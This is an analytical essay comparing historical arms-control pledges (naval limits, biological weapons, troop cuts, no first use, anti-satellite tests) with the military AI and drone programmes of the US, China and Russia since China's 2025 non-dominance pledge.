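On 6 February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to cap the tonnage of their aircraft carriers and capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of capital ships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. This gave the three largest navies a ratio of 5:5:3. With a few exceptions, the five countries also agreed to build no new capital ships for ten years.

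The Washington Naval Treaty was a pledge about capability, and the navies backed it by destroying ships. According to the online encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, the three largest navies had to give up 70 capital ships between them, some built and some only planned: 30 American, 23 British and 17 Japanese. The treaty provided for no inspectors, but they were hardly necessary for battleships, because these spent years in shipyards where foreign attachés could follow the work.

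Trust played little part in the Washington Conference. President Warren Harding had argued throughout his first hundred days in office for finishing a huge American naval building programme, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Japan therefore had reason to expect a much larger American fleet if the talks failed. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates and knew that Japan would settle for 60 percent of American strength if pressed. Many Japanese officers never accepted that figure as safe.

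The navies largely respected the battleship limits and competed in other types of ship. The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could build. According to *Treaty Cruiser*, countries treated those limits as a minimum too and began racing to build cruisers of the maximum size. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* explains that Japan wanted many heavily armed cruisers because it had fewer battleships. Talks in Geneva in 1927 failed to limit cruiser numbers, but in London in 1930 the three main navies agreed on limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it was leaving the Washington treaty, which expired two years later. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, compared with the 35,000 the treaty had allowed.

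A shortage of money explains part of the restraint. *Washington Naval Arms Limitation Treaty* lists the demand for economy at home among the pressures that led to the conference, and all three large navies might have built less anyway. But governments that wanted to save money still had to worry that a rival would find the money to build, and the fixed ratio eased that worry for over a decade. The treaty's collapse also had outside causes, including the Japanese army's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 and the growing influence in Tokyo of officers who had always opposed the ratio.

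### The American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969

President Richard Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. This pledge was about capability, and sceptics could check at least part of it. By 1972 the United States had destroyed its stocks, with American and foreign reporters watching, and had begun converting some of its laboratories to cancer research.

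A British proposal then led to the Biological Weapons Convention, which Washington and Moscow signed in April 1972. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the two superpowers removed a ban on research and the provisions for on-site checks when they negotiated the final text. The convention therefore had almost no means of holding the Soviet Union to its promise.

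Leitenberg dates Moscow's approval of a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme to the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons. The programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production sites. If Soviet leaders had expected a major war, they could have ordered its reserve factories to start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year.

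The evidence on whether Moscow believed Nixon is mixed. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons buildings in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet weapons scientists later recalled compulsory briefings at which the KGB told them the Americans were still at work. But Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have seen reports showing that the American programme had closed, and their agencies never found a secret one. The papers behind the Soviet decision remain classified, and the scientists who talked did not have the clearance to read them, so nobody outside Russia knows what Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, was told.

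The United States also undermined its own pledge. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to tell the Soviets, falsely, that a covert offensive programme was continuing. The White House and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of the year.

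Historians disagree about how much damage this did. Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggested in their book that the false stories may have led to a "massive expansion" of the Soviet anthrax programme, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from his interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the operation had not affected Moscow's decision to violate the convention. Both views could be right if the false stories influenced how much anthrax the Soviet Union made but not whether it violated the convention.

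The Politburo might still have gone ahead with its biological weapons programme even if it had fully believed Nixon. The Soviet programme dated from 1928, when no other country had one. By around 1970 its chief scientific advocate was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who feared that Soviet biology was falling far behind the West and saw the armed forces as the surest source of money. Colleagues credited him with saying that the Central Committee would never fund ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas acknowledges that the quote may be apocryphal. The General Staff worried about war with both the United States and China, and expected to keep the programme secret.

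In the worked example's terms, the Soviet Union got a bonus from building whatever its rival did. American restraint may even have increased that bonus, because a country without such weapons would have been less prepared to defend against them.

Those who doubted Nixon said that the work of the closed laboratories had moved to universities and private companies. Visits to the old army buildings could not have disproved this.

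### Gorbachev's troop cuts, 1988

On 7 December 1988, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that his country would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people over two years, whether or not anyone else did the same. It would withdraw 50,000 of those troops and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and disband six tank divisions. Across Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union, it would give up 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft. The Soviet Union then had about 5.2 million troops and 53,000 tanks, according to Fischer's *At Cold War's End*.

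No treaty bound Gorbachev to his pledge, but outsiders could count the tanks as they left. He also promised to remove assault units trained to cross rivers, which an army needs more for invading than for defending its own territory.

*Reagan, Gorbachev and Bush at Governor's Island* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2008) publishes documents from Soviet archives which show that Gorbachev meant the speech to build trust and speed up disarmament. They also show that, though sincere, he was hiding the true scale of Soviet military spending. He warned the Politburo that if it became public, "all our new thinking and our new foreign policy will go to hell".

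American analysts did not see the cuts coming. In a November 1988 intelligence estimate, they judged that Moscow would prefer to negotiate mutual reductions, which could take years. On the day of the speech, Douglas MacEachin, the CIA's chief Soviet analyst, told a Senate committee that talk of very large cuts was unfounded, before news of the 500,000-troop cut reached the room. The next day, the Los Angeles Times' *Skeptical U.S. Aides Ponder Kremlin 'Gift' of Troop Cut* (1988) reported that Pentagon officials worried the cut would make NATO complacent.

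Within about three months, American intelligence agencies had made what the Director of Central Intelligence's *Trends and Developments in Warsaw Pact Theater Forces and Doctrine* (1989) calls a "dramatic alteration in our forecast" of Soviet forces. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency dissented because he considered large cuts beyond those already announced less likely than his colleagues did.

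Opinion about Gorbachev's aims changed more slowly. In April 1989 some analysts still saw his policies as a tactical pause, while others saw a lasting change, according to the National Intelligence Council's *Soviet Policy Towards the West* (1989). The agencies listed what would persuade them over the next two or three years that the change was lasting: real liberalisation in Eastern Europe, full delivery of the promised cuts and a substantial shift of arms factories to civilian production.

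The National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (1989) found that by the autumn, roughly halfway through the withdrawal period, about half of the promised units and equipment had left Eastern Europe. Across the wider region west of the Urals, Moscow had made only 16 percent of the promised tank reductions. It was not destroying the tanks it withdrew, although its top officers had said in January that it would. It was also adding artillery to the divisions that stayed. American intelligence still judged the withdrawal to be real.

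In September 1989 the Director of Central Intelligence estimated that NATO would have four or five weeks' warning of the most likely kind of attack, and that the cuts by Moscow and its allies would add about two weeks once complete. A NATO commander could rely on those two weeks without judging Gorbachev's intentions. The National Intelligence Council's *Assessing the Future of the Soviet Military* (April 1990) forecast that the changes would significantly weaken the Soviet army's ability to attack.

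US policy changed more slowly than US intelligence assessments. President George H. W. Bush ordered a review that took months, and in May 1989 he said of the Soviet Union that "promises are never enough". He did not sign a treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons until July 1991, and he withdrew most short-range ones that autumn. Savranskaya and Blanton argue that he could have achieved both much earlier. Soviet documents support their view that Moscow was willing, but Bush's advisers could not read those documents in 1989. Some allies also had their own reasons to go slowly. According to the National Security Archive (2018), Italian officials complained that they would struggle to keep up defence spending if the public saw less of a Soviet threat.

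The effect of the pledge is hard to isolate because so much else happened at once. American analysts thought the Soviet Union was cutting its army mainly to rescue its economy, which a hostile government might also have done. Communist rule then collapsed across Eastern Europe in late 1989, and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, stopped working as a military force. The West would have felt safer after that even if Gorbachev had never given the speech.

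### No first use of nuclear weapons, 1964 and 1982

When China first tested a nuclear weapon, in October 1964, it promised never to be the first to use one. The Soviet Union made the same promise in June 1982, in a message from Brezhnev to the United Nations. Both pledges were about the use of nuclear weapons, and neither eliminated any.

The Soviet pledge not to use nuclear weapons first required Moscow to give up little. In a declassified analysis of Warsaw Pact writings, the CIA concluded that the alliance expected to win a war in Europe with conventional forces. Soviet leaders would therefore use nuclear weapons first only to pre-empt a large NATO nuclear strike or to avoid general defeat, which Pact theorists considered a remote possibility. NATO, by contrast, relied on the threat of first use to make up for its smaller armies. Even if it had fully believed Brezhnev, it would still have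 faced a larger army and had the same reason to keep the threat.

American planners did not believe the Soviet pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and evidence from the archives suggests they were right. Warsaw Pact plans for preventive or pre-emptive nuclear war survived until 1986, according to the Washington Examiner's *Combing the Cold War Archives*. Few people outside Moscow would have read the pledge as allowing a strike to pre-empt an enemy launch already under way, though a Soviet general might have argued that this was not really "first" use. Russia dropped the promise in 1993, when its conventional forces were in decline.

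Soviet and East German leaders also disbelieved evidence of NATO's restraint. According to the Wilson Center's *East German Spying Reveals NATO War Plans*, East German spies stole NATO's actual war plans, which were essentially defensive, but the leaders thought they were cover for a coming first strike. Leaders who are already certain of an attack can discount even a rival's secret orders to its own officers.

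China's forces were more consistent with its pledge. For decades it kept a small arsenal and, by most accounts, stored its warheads apart from its missiles, which made it poorly prepared to launch a surprise attack. Even so, the pledge did little to reassure Soviet leaders. In 1969, after fighting on the Chinese border, Soviet officials began sounding out foreign reactions to a strike on China's nuclear installations. Zilinskas cites two Soviet officials who told Americans in April 1970 that it would eventually be necessary to destroy China's arsenal, even if that meant using nuclear weapons.

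The United States has never made a matching promise. Its planners point out that a government could drop the pledge in the middle of a crisis and nobody could stop it. They also see gaps in the wording, since a Chinese leader might decide that a conventional attack on nuclear missile bases released him from the promise. Apart from doubts about Beijing's honesty, Washington has also held back because Japan, South Korea and other allies depend on American nuclear protection.

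China's arsenal is now growing quickly. The Pentagon put it in the low 200s in 2020. By December 2025 the American estimate was about 600 operational warheads, with roughly 1,000 expected by 2030, as reported in the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025). US intelligence also believes China is working toward the ability to launch on warning, which means firing after sensors detect incoming missiles but before they land.

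Beijing presents its nuclear buildup as a way to protect its ability to retaliate. In its white paper, China's State Council Information Office promises no first use "at any time and under any circumstances". As evidence of past restraint, it cites the closure of weapons facilities in Chongqing and Qinghai and says China has conducted fewer nuclear tests than the other recognised nuclear powers. In *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, Rust (2025), an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, finds the defensive explanation credible. Chinese experts have long worried that an American first strike could destroy most of China's missiles and that missile defences could stop the rest, and building more warheads is a response to that worry. Rust adds that China might be more willing to discuss ways of reducing nuclear risks if it were more confident in its arsenal.

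The growth of China's nuclear arsenal does not break its no-first-use pledge, because a country needs weapons that can survive an attack in order to retaliate. But the same weapons would make first use more practical if China changed its mind, so a careful American planner gives the pledge less weight than when the arsenal was small. The growth is harder to reconcile with China's other promise, never to join a nuclear arms race in numbers or scale. Beijing can argue that even 1,000 warheads would leave it far behind the United States and Russia, which have several thousand each.

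### The moratorium on anti-satellite missile tests, 2022

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its old satellites with a missile. The strike scattered more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris, and astronauts on the International Space Station had to take shelter. On 18 April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of missiles fired from Earth at satellites.

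The United States gave up little by promising not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests. It had already shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite, and it had more spacecraft to lose to debris than anyone else. The promise was also very narrow, since the United States kept its interceptors and jammers and could still rehearse without hitting anything. Yet a breach would be almost impossible to hide, because government and commercial radars in several countries would detect the fragments within hours. Rivals could therefore check whether the United States was keeping its promise without having to judge its motives.

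Within two years of the US pledge not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, 37 countries had made the same commitment, including the whole European Union, Britain, Japan and South Korea. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted by 155 to 9 to call on every state to make it. China and Russia voted against, and India abstained. Those three are the only countries apart from the United States that have destroyed a satellite with a missile, so the pledge spread mainly among states that had never carried out such a test.

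China and Russia objected that the moratorium leaves existing weapons in place, and they prefer their own draft treaty against weapons in space. The United States replies that nobody could verify that treaty and that it would not cover ground-based missiles. Military competition in space has continued in forms the moratorium does not cover. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. The Pentagon has awarded eighteen contracts for prototype space-based interceptors for its Golden Dome missile defence, which Russia and China call "deeply destabilizing", according to the Arms Control Association.

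No country destroyed a satellite with a missile in the three years after Harris's announcement, but this is weak evidence that the pledge worked, because such shots were already rare. States had carried out four in the previous fifteen years, and at that rate, three years would pass without one nearly half the time by chance. China had also drawn heavy criticism for the debris from its 2007 test and had not repeated it in the years before the United States made its pledge.

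### What the cases have in common

| Pledge | What outsiders could check | What the rival believed | What the rival did | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval limits, 1922 | Battleships, in dock and at sea | That the limits would mostly hold | Stopped building battleships, built cruisers | Tight budgets; later, politics in Tokyo |
| US renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Destroyed stocks, but no proof that secret work had ended | Unclear; many Soviet scientists heard it was a lie | Expanded its own programme | Scientists' lobbying, secrecy, fear of war |
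| Soviet troop cuts, 1988 | Units and tanks leaving Eastern Europe | The cuts within months, the motive much later | Revised its estimates quickly and its policy slowly | Economic crisis; collapse of the Warsaw Pact |
| Soviet no first use, 1982 | Almost nothing | That it was propaganda | Kept the option of first use | NATO's smaller armies |
| Chinese no first use, 1964 | Size and readiness of the arsenal | Partly believed, less so as the arsenal grows | Kept the option of first use | Promises to allies |
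| US anti-satellite test moratorium, 2022 | Any breach, within hours | Little need for trust | China and Russia refused to join but held no such tests for three years | Such tests were already rare |

Whether outsiders believed a pledge depended more on what they could see than on who made it. Gorbachev is the clearest example. He promised troop cuts, which foreigners could check, and largely delivered them. He also inherited a promise not to have biological weapons, which foreigners couldn't check, and the Soviet Union still had an illegal programme. The American and British governments learned its extent from a laboratory director who defected in October 1989. Their officials pressed Gorbachev to close it up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, but he failed to do so and repeatedly denied that it existed. Leitenberg says Politburo documents leave no doubt that he knew. Judging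 Gorbachev as generally honest or generally dishonest would therefore have led to a mistake about one of the two promises.

This also makes the Bush administration's caution look more reasonable. Its members were wrong to doubt the withdrawal, but the Soviet Union was breaking a major arms control treaty while they hesitated.

The naval and space cases suggest that a limit can hold while competition moves to weapons it doesn't cover. Such a limit can still be useful, since cruisers were cheaper than battleships and jammers leave no debris in orbit. But a government that counted only the weapons covered by a promise would overestimate how much its rival had given up.

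No rival in the five cases built less because of a bare statement of good intentions. The clearest mutual restraint came from the naval treaty, in which the sides traded specific concessions. Even then, tight budgets may have already forced the limits that the treaty recorded.

### Why five cases prove little

Governments tend to promise what they were already inclined to do. Nixon gave up weapons that his own administration thought had little military use, and Brezhnev renounced a first strike that he did not expect to need. A government that keeps such a promise might have acted the same way without making it. Showing that the promise made a difference would require a comparison with a similar government that made no pledge, and there rarely is one.

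The surviving records also bias the evidence. Historians know about the Soviet biological programme because scientists defected and the state collapsed. A country that broke a similar promise and remained intact might still appear to have kept it. Kept promises can also go unnoticed, because historians rarely write about weapons that governments quietly chose not to build. The five cases can therefore show how a pledge may succeed or fail, but not how often pledges work.

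### How far software resembles ships, troops and tests

Of the earlier cases, biological weapons have the most in common with military AI. Civilian and weapons laboratories used much the same equipment, as civilian and military programmers do now, and an army could move its work into a university or a company. A country could also destroy its biological weapons and keep the means to make them again. Zilinskas presumes that Russia still has the old cultures and written recipes that scientists could use to do so. Similarly, a government could delete a targeting model in front of foreign inspectors and keep a copy on a hard drive.

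The Soviet scientists raised money by exaggerating American progress to people who could not check it. An AI developer that wants public funds today has a similar reason to exaggerate what a foreign rival can do.

The comparison with germ warfare is limited because most states found it repugnant and could give it up without much loss, whereas armed forces want AI for everything from repairs to targeting. The Soviet Union also had to hide its illegal germ weapons programme, while China and the United States advertise much of their military AI.

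Few uses of military AI produce evidence as easy to detect as a cloud of debris. A drone that attacks without a human decision may leave the same wreckage as one with a pilot, so a moratorium on such attacks would be harder to monitor than the space pledge. The 2024 American and Chinese statement on human control over nuclear use has the same problem. Like no first use, it concerns a decision that outsiders would see only through its consequences, if at all.

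Large data centres are the closest equivalent in AI to battleships. Rivals could count them much as naval attachés counted hulls, but military data centres would be harder to identify, because battleships had no civilian use and their guns were visible to foreign observers. A cap on data centres might also push armed forces towards smaller models that need less computing power, as the cap on battleships pushed navies towards cruisers.

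## Whether military AI programmes changed after the pledges

China promised in its November 2025 white paper not to join an AI arms race. That promise could have worked by leading China to slow or reshape its own military AI programme, or by leading the United States to build less because it expected a more restrained rival. A year later, there is no sign that the United States built less, and there is too little evidence to tell whether China changed its programme.

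Outsiders can look for changes in military AI programmes in several kinds of evidence. Budgets give the earliest hint of what a government wants, but they don't separate AI from other spending. Procurement notices list what an army wants to buy, except for secret purchases. New organisations show who will have money and authority. Doctrine sets out how officers should fight, sometimes with weapons they don't yet have. Weapons in service are the firmest evidence, but they usually appear years after a programme changes.

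Trump changed US military spending plans soon after China's pledge, although defence planning is slow and a year might be too soon to expect a reaction. On 7 January 2026, six weeks after the pledge, he announced that the military budget should be $1.5 trillion instead of $1 trillion, citing "very troubled and dangerous times", as the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) records. The Pentagon published that request, for the fiscal year beginning in October 2026, less than five months after the white paper.

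Whether a programme grows or shrinks after a pledge is, by itself, weak evidence of the pledge's effect. If China bought fewer drones next year, it might be keeping its word, or it might have run short of money or found that the drones didn't work. A programme that keeps growing might have grown faster without the pledge. The best evidence would be a plan that predates a pledge and changes after it, together with officials telling their own government that the pledge was the reason.

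### From Replicator to the Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States has no promise of non-dominance to break, but its programmes can still show whether China's promises affected it.

In August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced the Replicator initiative, which aimed to put several thousand "attritable" autonomous systems, meaning ones cheap enough to lose in battle, into service within two years. She said they were needed because China had more ships, missiles and people. By the deadline, hundreds had been delivered, according to press reports.

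Under the Trump administration, the Pentagon kept Replicator but moved it to Special Operations Command and renamed it the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), according to DroneXL (2026). By May 2026 Hegseth had announced a "sub-unified" command for autonomous warfare, one level below the main combatant commands, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted. In June, senators proposed a command under a four-star general, according to *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026). Around the end of June, Hegseth put DAWG, the Pentagon's counter-drone task force and its Defense Innovation Unit under a single manager for unmanned systems.

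On 30 September 2026 he announced the four-star Autonomous Warfare Command. It would have some of the powers of a separate armed service, including its own budget, its own career paths and the authority to buy equipment. The United States had 11 combatant commands, the newest created in 2019 for space, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

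The announcement came only days after Xi left Washington. Hegseth had been working towards a command of this kind since the spring, so the talks probably did not provoke him, though they did not stop him. A Chinese official could still easily take the announcement as an insult, or as proof that the Americans had never meant what they said at the summit.

The command is still mostly a plan. According to Ryan's *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), Hegseth's two-page memorandum sets a target of 1 October 2027 and says the Pentagon will work with Congress on legislation. A further memo of 3 December asks for a plan for naming a commander, due by early January. The command needs support in the annual defence policy bill, but that support looks doubtful, judging by Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

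The command may also involve less autonomy than its name suggests, because it will deal with unmanned systems of all kinds, and many drones have a human pilot on the ground. But the officials preparing it want the Pentagon to decide which systems to buy in quantity based on results from competitions, exercises and combat. They told companies in October that they were after "sustained American military advantage", according to The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*. China had asked major powers to give up that ambition.

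### What the Pentagon requested and what Congress approved

Press reports that the United States is putting $74 billion into drones and counter-drone technology refer to a presidential budget request. Congress decides whether to appropriate the money, and the Pentagon then signs contracts and eventually pays the bills. The amount can shrink at every step.

The $74.6 billion figure is the total of two sums that Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, described at a briefing in April 2026. The first is $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and logistics in contested areas. The second is $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as drones that fly alongside fighter aircraft. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) reports both.

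| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pentagon's request for 2026 | $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone work |
| DAWG's actual funding for 2026 | $225.9 million |
| Pentagon's request for 2027 | $53.6 billion and $21 billion, as above |
| House committee's bill for 2027 | $1 billion for DAWG and $1.4 billion for the counter-drone task force |
| Senate committee's bill for 2027 | $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an extra $3 billion for DAWG and $2 billion for the task force |
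| Full-year funding enacted for 2027 by early December 2026 | None |

The Pentagon asked for up to $54.6 billion for DAWG, more than 240 times the $225.9 million the office had received. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) said this was apparently the largest one-year rise for any defence programme or office. Much of the increase comes from moving existing work into DAWG's budget. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings all unmanned efforts together, including training and maintenance. A fairer comparison is with the $13.4 billion the Pentagon had requested for autonomy a year earlier, which makes the increase about fourfold. Even this comparison is rough, because the two years' categories differ.

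Nor is all of it for weapons that choose their own targets. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the $53.6 billion as follows:

- $16.85 billion to buy unmanned systems for use in the air, on land and at sea
- $14.4 billion for defences against drones, including protection for more than 250 sites
- $13.53 billion for contested logistics
- $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy"
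- $4.32 billion for people, exercises and upkeep

Collaborative autonomy, the item closest to what worries people about military AI, accounts for about 8 percent. A rival might be more interested in the $46 billion the same document lists for AI infrastructure, much of it owned by the government. This would pay for computing centres at home and abroad and for portable ones near the front. The document also lists $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", with the details classified.

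Congress has been unenthusiastic. The Pentagon put the whole $53.6 billion into a $350 billion package it hoped to pass through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. The budget resolutions in both chambers allowed only $60 billion for defence, according to CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*. In early December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that reconciliation would probably not work, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*. He still hoped to find the money another way.

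The committees' ordinary spending bills contain far less for drones. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* provides about a twelfth of the April figure, though the services' budgets may include more drone money elsewhere. Neither bill is law. A stopgap funds the government until 11 December, largely at the previous year's levels. Under such a stopgap, the Pentagon generally cannot start new programmes or raise production rates.

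Even money that Congress approves takes time to spend. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complains that the Pentagon had committed only half of the $156.2 billion in defence money from the 2025 reconciliation law almost a year after it passed. A Chinese analyst who assumed that the United States would spend $74 billion in 2027 would therefore be badly wrong about American drones next year.

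The analyst would be less wrong about American intentions. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that if the package failed, he would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to protect the cheap autonomous ones. Members of Congress were reluctant because they objected to the procedure, the war with Iran and the size of the budget, not because they trusted Beijing. The Senate committee named China first among the adversaries that justified its bill.

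Trump's $1.5 trillion request matters for the earlier argument over whether this is an arms race. It would have been 42 percent above the previous year, compared with the 10 percent threshold in Wallace's test. If Congress had approved it, the United States would have met its half of that test.

### What China has bought

China's side is much harder to establish. Beijing announced a defence budget increase of about 7 percent for 2026, after 7.2 percent in each of the three previous years. Taken at face value, these figures show steady growth below Wallace's threshold, which fits China's claim that it does not race in spending. They also show no meaningful slowdown after the white paper.

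But the official total leaves a lot out. In its December 2024 report to Congress on China's military, the Pentagon estimated that actual spending was 40 to 90 percent higher than Beijing had announced, or $330 billion to $450 billion. The Pentagon has reasons to favour large numbers. Still, the gap between its low and high estimates is $120 billion, more than the entire American request for drones, AI infrastructure and the rest of the technology package. No one could tell from these totals whether China had doubled or halved its purchases of military AI.

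Researchers have therefore turned to procurement records, which Chinese military units publish so that companies can bid. A 2021 study by CSET used contracts from 2020 to estimate that the Chinese military was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. A later CSET report, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and universities with military ties won many of the contracts. But nearly three-quarters of the organisations that won at least two contracts were newer kinds of supplier with no declared state ownership, and most of those had been founded since 2010.

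These studies don't show that purchases multiplied between 2020 and 2024, because the researchers searched different records in different ways. Neither covers secret contracts. A notice may also lead to a laboratory prototype that no unit ever uses.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), also from CSET, examines an earlier stage of procurement, using thousands of requests for proposals from the same two years. Chinese units wanted AI for drones and other unmanned vehicles, for finding and tracking targets, and for advising commanders. The US military wants broadly the same things. The Chinese requests match what Chinese strategists call "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI speeds up each step from detecting an enemy to deciding on an attack.

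Both of the newer studies stop in December 2024, eleven months before China promised to stay out of an AI arms race, so they can't test that pledge. They do show a broad effort by China to buy military AI in the years after its 2021 appeal against seeking absolute military advantage, though China had never promised to stop buying it.

In October 2025 the Chinese Communist Party's recommendations for the next five-year plan called for faster development of "unmanned and intelligent" combat forces and of defences against them. Beijing published the white paper, with its promise not to race, a month later. Officials drafting each text probably knew about the other, so the promise was probably never meant to slow the programme down.

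China also displayed combat drones designed to fly with crewed fighters, large underwater drones and four-legged robots at its military parade in September 2025. In early 2026 state television showed a single soldier supervising a swarm of about 200 drones. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the state arms maker Norinco had unveiled a military vehicle that uses a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Reuters also described research at Xi'an Technological University in which a DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task the researchers said would take human planners 48 hours.

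A government chooses what foreigners see at a parade, and weapons on a truck may be years from service. Chinese officers have been frank about the difficulties when writing for one another. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a CSET review of 59 Chinese-language journal articles, found that experts worried about poor data, inadequate testing and systems that commanders would not trust. Many of these articles were written to improve the armed forces, not to impress foreigners, so they are better evidence than the parade.

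### Russia's wartime production

Russia promised little on military AI, so there are few pledges to compare its programme with. Its war in Ukraine explains most of what it has done. Putin has said that Russian forces received about 140,000 drones in 2023 and that industry made more than 1.5 million in 2024. Outsiders cannot audit these figures, which come from a party to the war, but a steep rise is clear from the fighting.

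Most of these drones are cheap and have a human pilot. Autonomy has spread because jamming can cut the pilot's radio link in the last few hundred metres, and software that has locked on to a vehicle can then finish the attack. Ukraine's military intelligence has described a more autonomous Russian drone, the V2U, which searches for targets by itself using a commercial American computer module. Ukraine has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as alarming and in embarrassing the companies whose parts turn up in them, but it also has the wreckage as evidence.

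Ukraine created a separate branch for unmanned systems in 2024, and Russia did the same in late 2025. Ryan points out that both had such organisations before Hegseth announced his. A foreign pledge about AI would probably not have changed any of this, because Russian commanders want drones that survive Ukrainian jamming, and neither Washington nor Beijing can promise them that.

### What drives the building

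Four explanations for the growth in military AI recur in officials' statements and budgets: fear of the rival, lessons from current wars, progress in commercial technology, and the interests of companies and the armed services. A pledge not to seek dominance mainly affects the first. If a state would build military AI for the other reasons anyway, whether its rival's pledge is sincere makes little difference, as in the version of the worked example where building brought its own bonus.

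Evidence that the United States and China fear each other's aims is easy to find. Hicks justified Replicator by pointing to China. At a hearing in June 2025, a speaker quoted Hegseth's charge that China "seeks to become a hegemonic power in Asia" and said he was right (Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, 2025). That charge directly contradicts China's pledge not to seek dominance. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Trump has warned that broad restraints on AI could give China an advantage, while Beijing sees many American technology controls as attempts to preserve dominance.

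Such statements are imperfect evidence, because an official who wants money from Congress will mention China whether or not China is the reason. Officials have less to gain from crediting Ukraine, yet they mention it constantly. At the April briefing, Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helps set the Pentagon's priorities, defended the drone request by describing drones fighting drones in Ukraine. Hegseth spoke of "Ukraine's lesson" when he announced the new command, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. The US Army is also planning a largely unmanned first line of defence in Europe that draws on the same war, according to testimony at a Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) hearing in May.

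The Iran war added to the demand. The Associated Press' *US military pushes for boost in 2027 spending on drones* (2026) linked the April request to drones and air defences used in that war. In June the White House asked for extra money, mostly to cover the war's costs. CSIS found that almost $12 billion of it was for drones, satellites, advanced computing and similar priorities.

The Pentagon was worried about China long before 2022, and for most of that time it bought small numbers of expensive ships and aircraft. It turned to large numbers of cheap drones after Ukraine had shown what they could do. This also suggests that the war in Ukraine explains what the United States is buying and when it started, while concern about China does more to explain how many drones it wants and why Replicator focused on the Pacific.

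The two motives can also be hard to separate. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role in war to a key one, citing AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran. Beijing both learned about tactics from that war and saw what its main rival could do. An American promise about aims would not undo either, because Chinese planners would still have seen that the weapons worked.

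Military AI depends on commercial progress. Hegseth attributed the spread of precise weapons to cheap computing, "superintelligence" and commercial manufacturing. Companies built most of that technology for civilian customers. Many of the winning firms in the Chinese procurement records are recently founded, which suggests a similar dependence there. A pledge between governments would have almost no effect on this progress, because a state that promised its companies would stop improving their models would harm its own economy.

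Industry and service interests plausibly play a role, but this is harder to prove. Hegseth chose Elon Musk of SpaceX, Palmer Luckey, the founder of the drone maker Anduril, and the politician Newt Gingrich to lead a study of future warfare. Their work includes identifying capabilities the Pentagon lacks, and SpaceX and Anduril both sell to the Pentagon. But drone makers' influence did not persuade Congress to pass the $350 billion package, and Michael's willingness to cut older weapons sets new contractors against established ones. Industry probably has more effect on which systems are chosen than on whether the United States competes at all.

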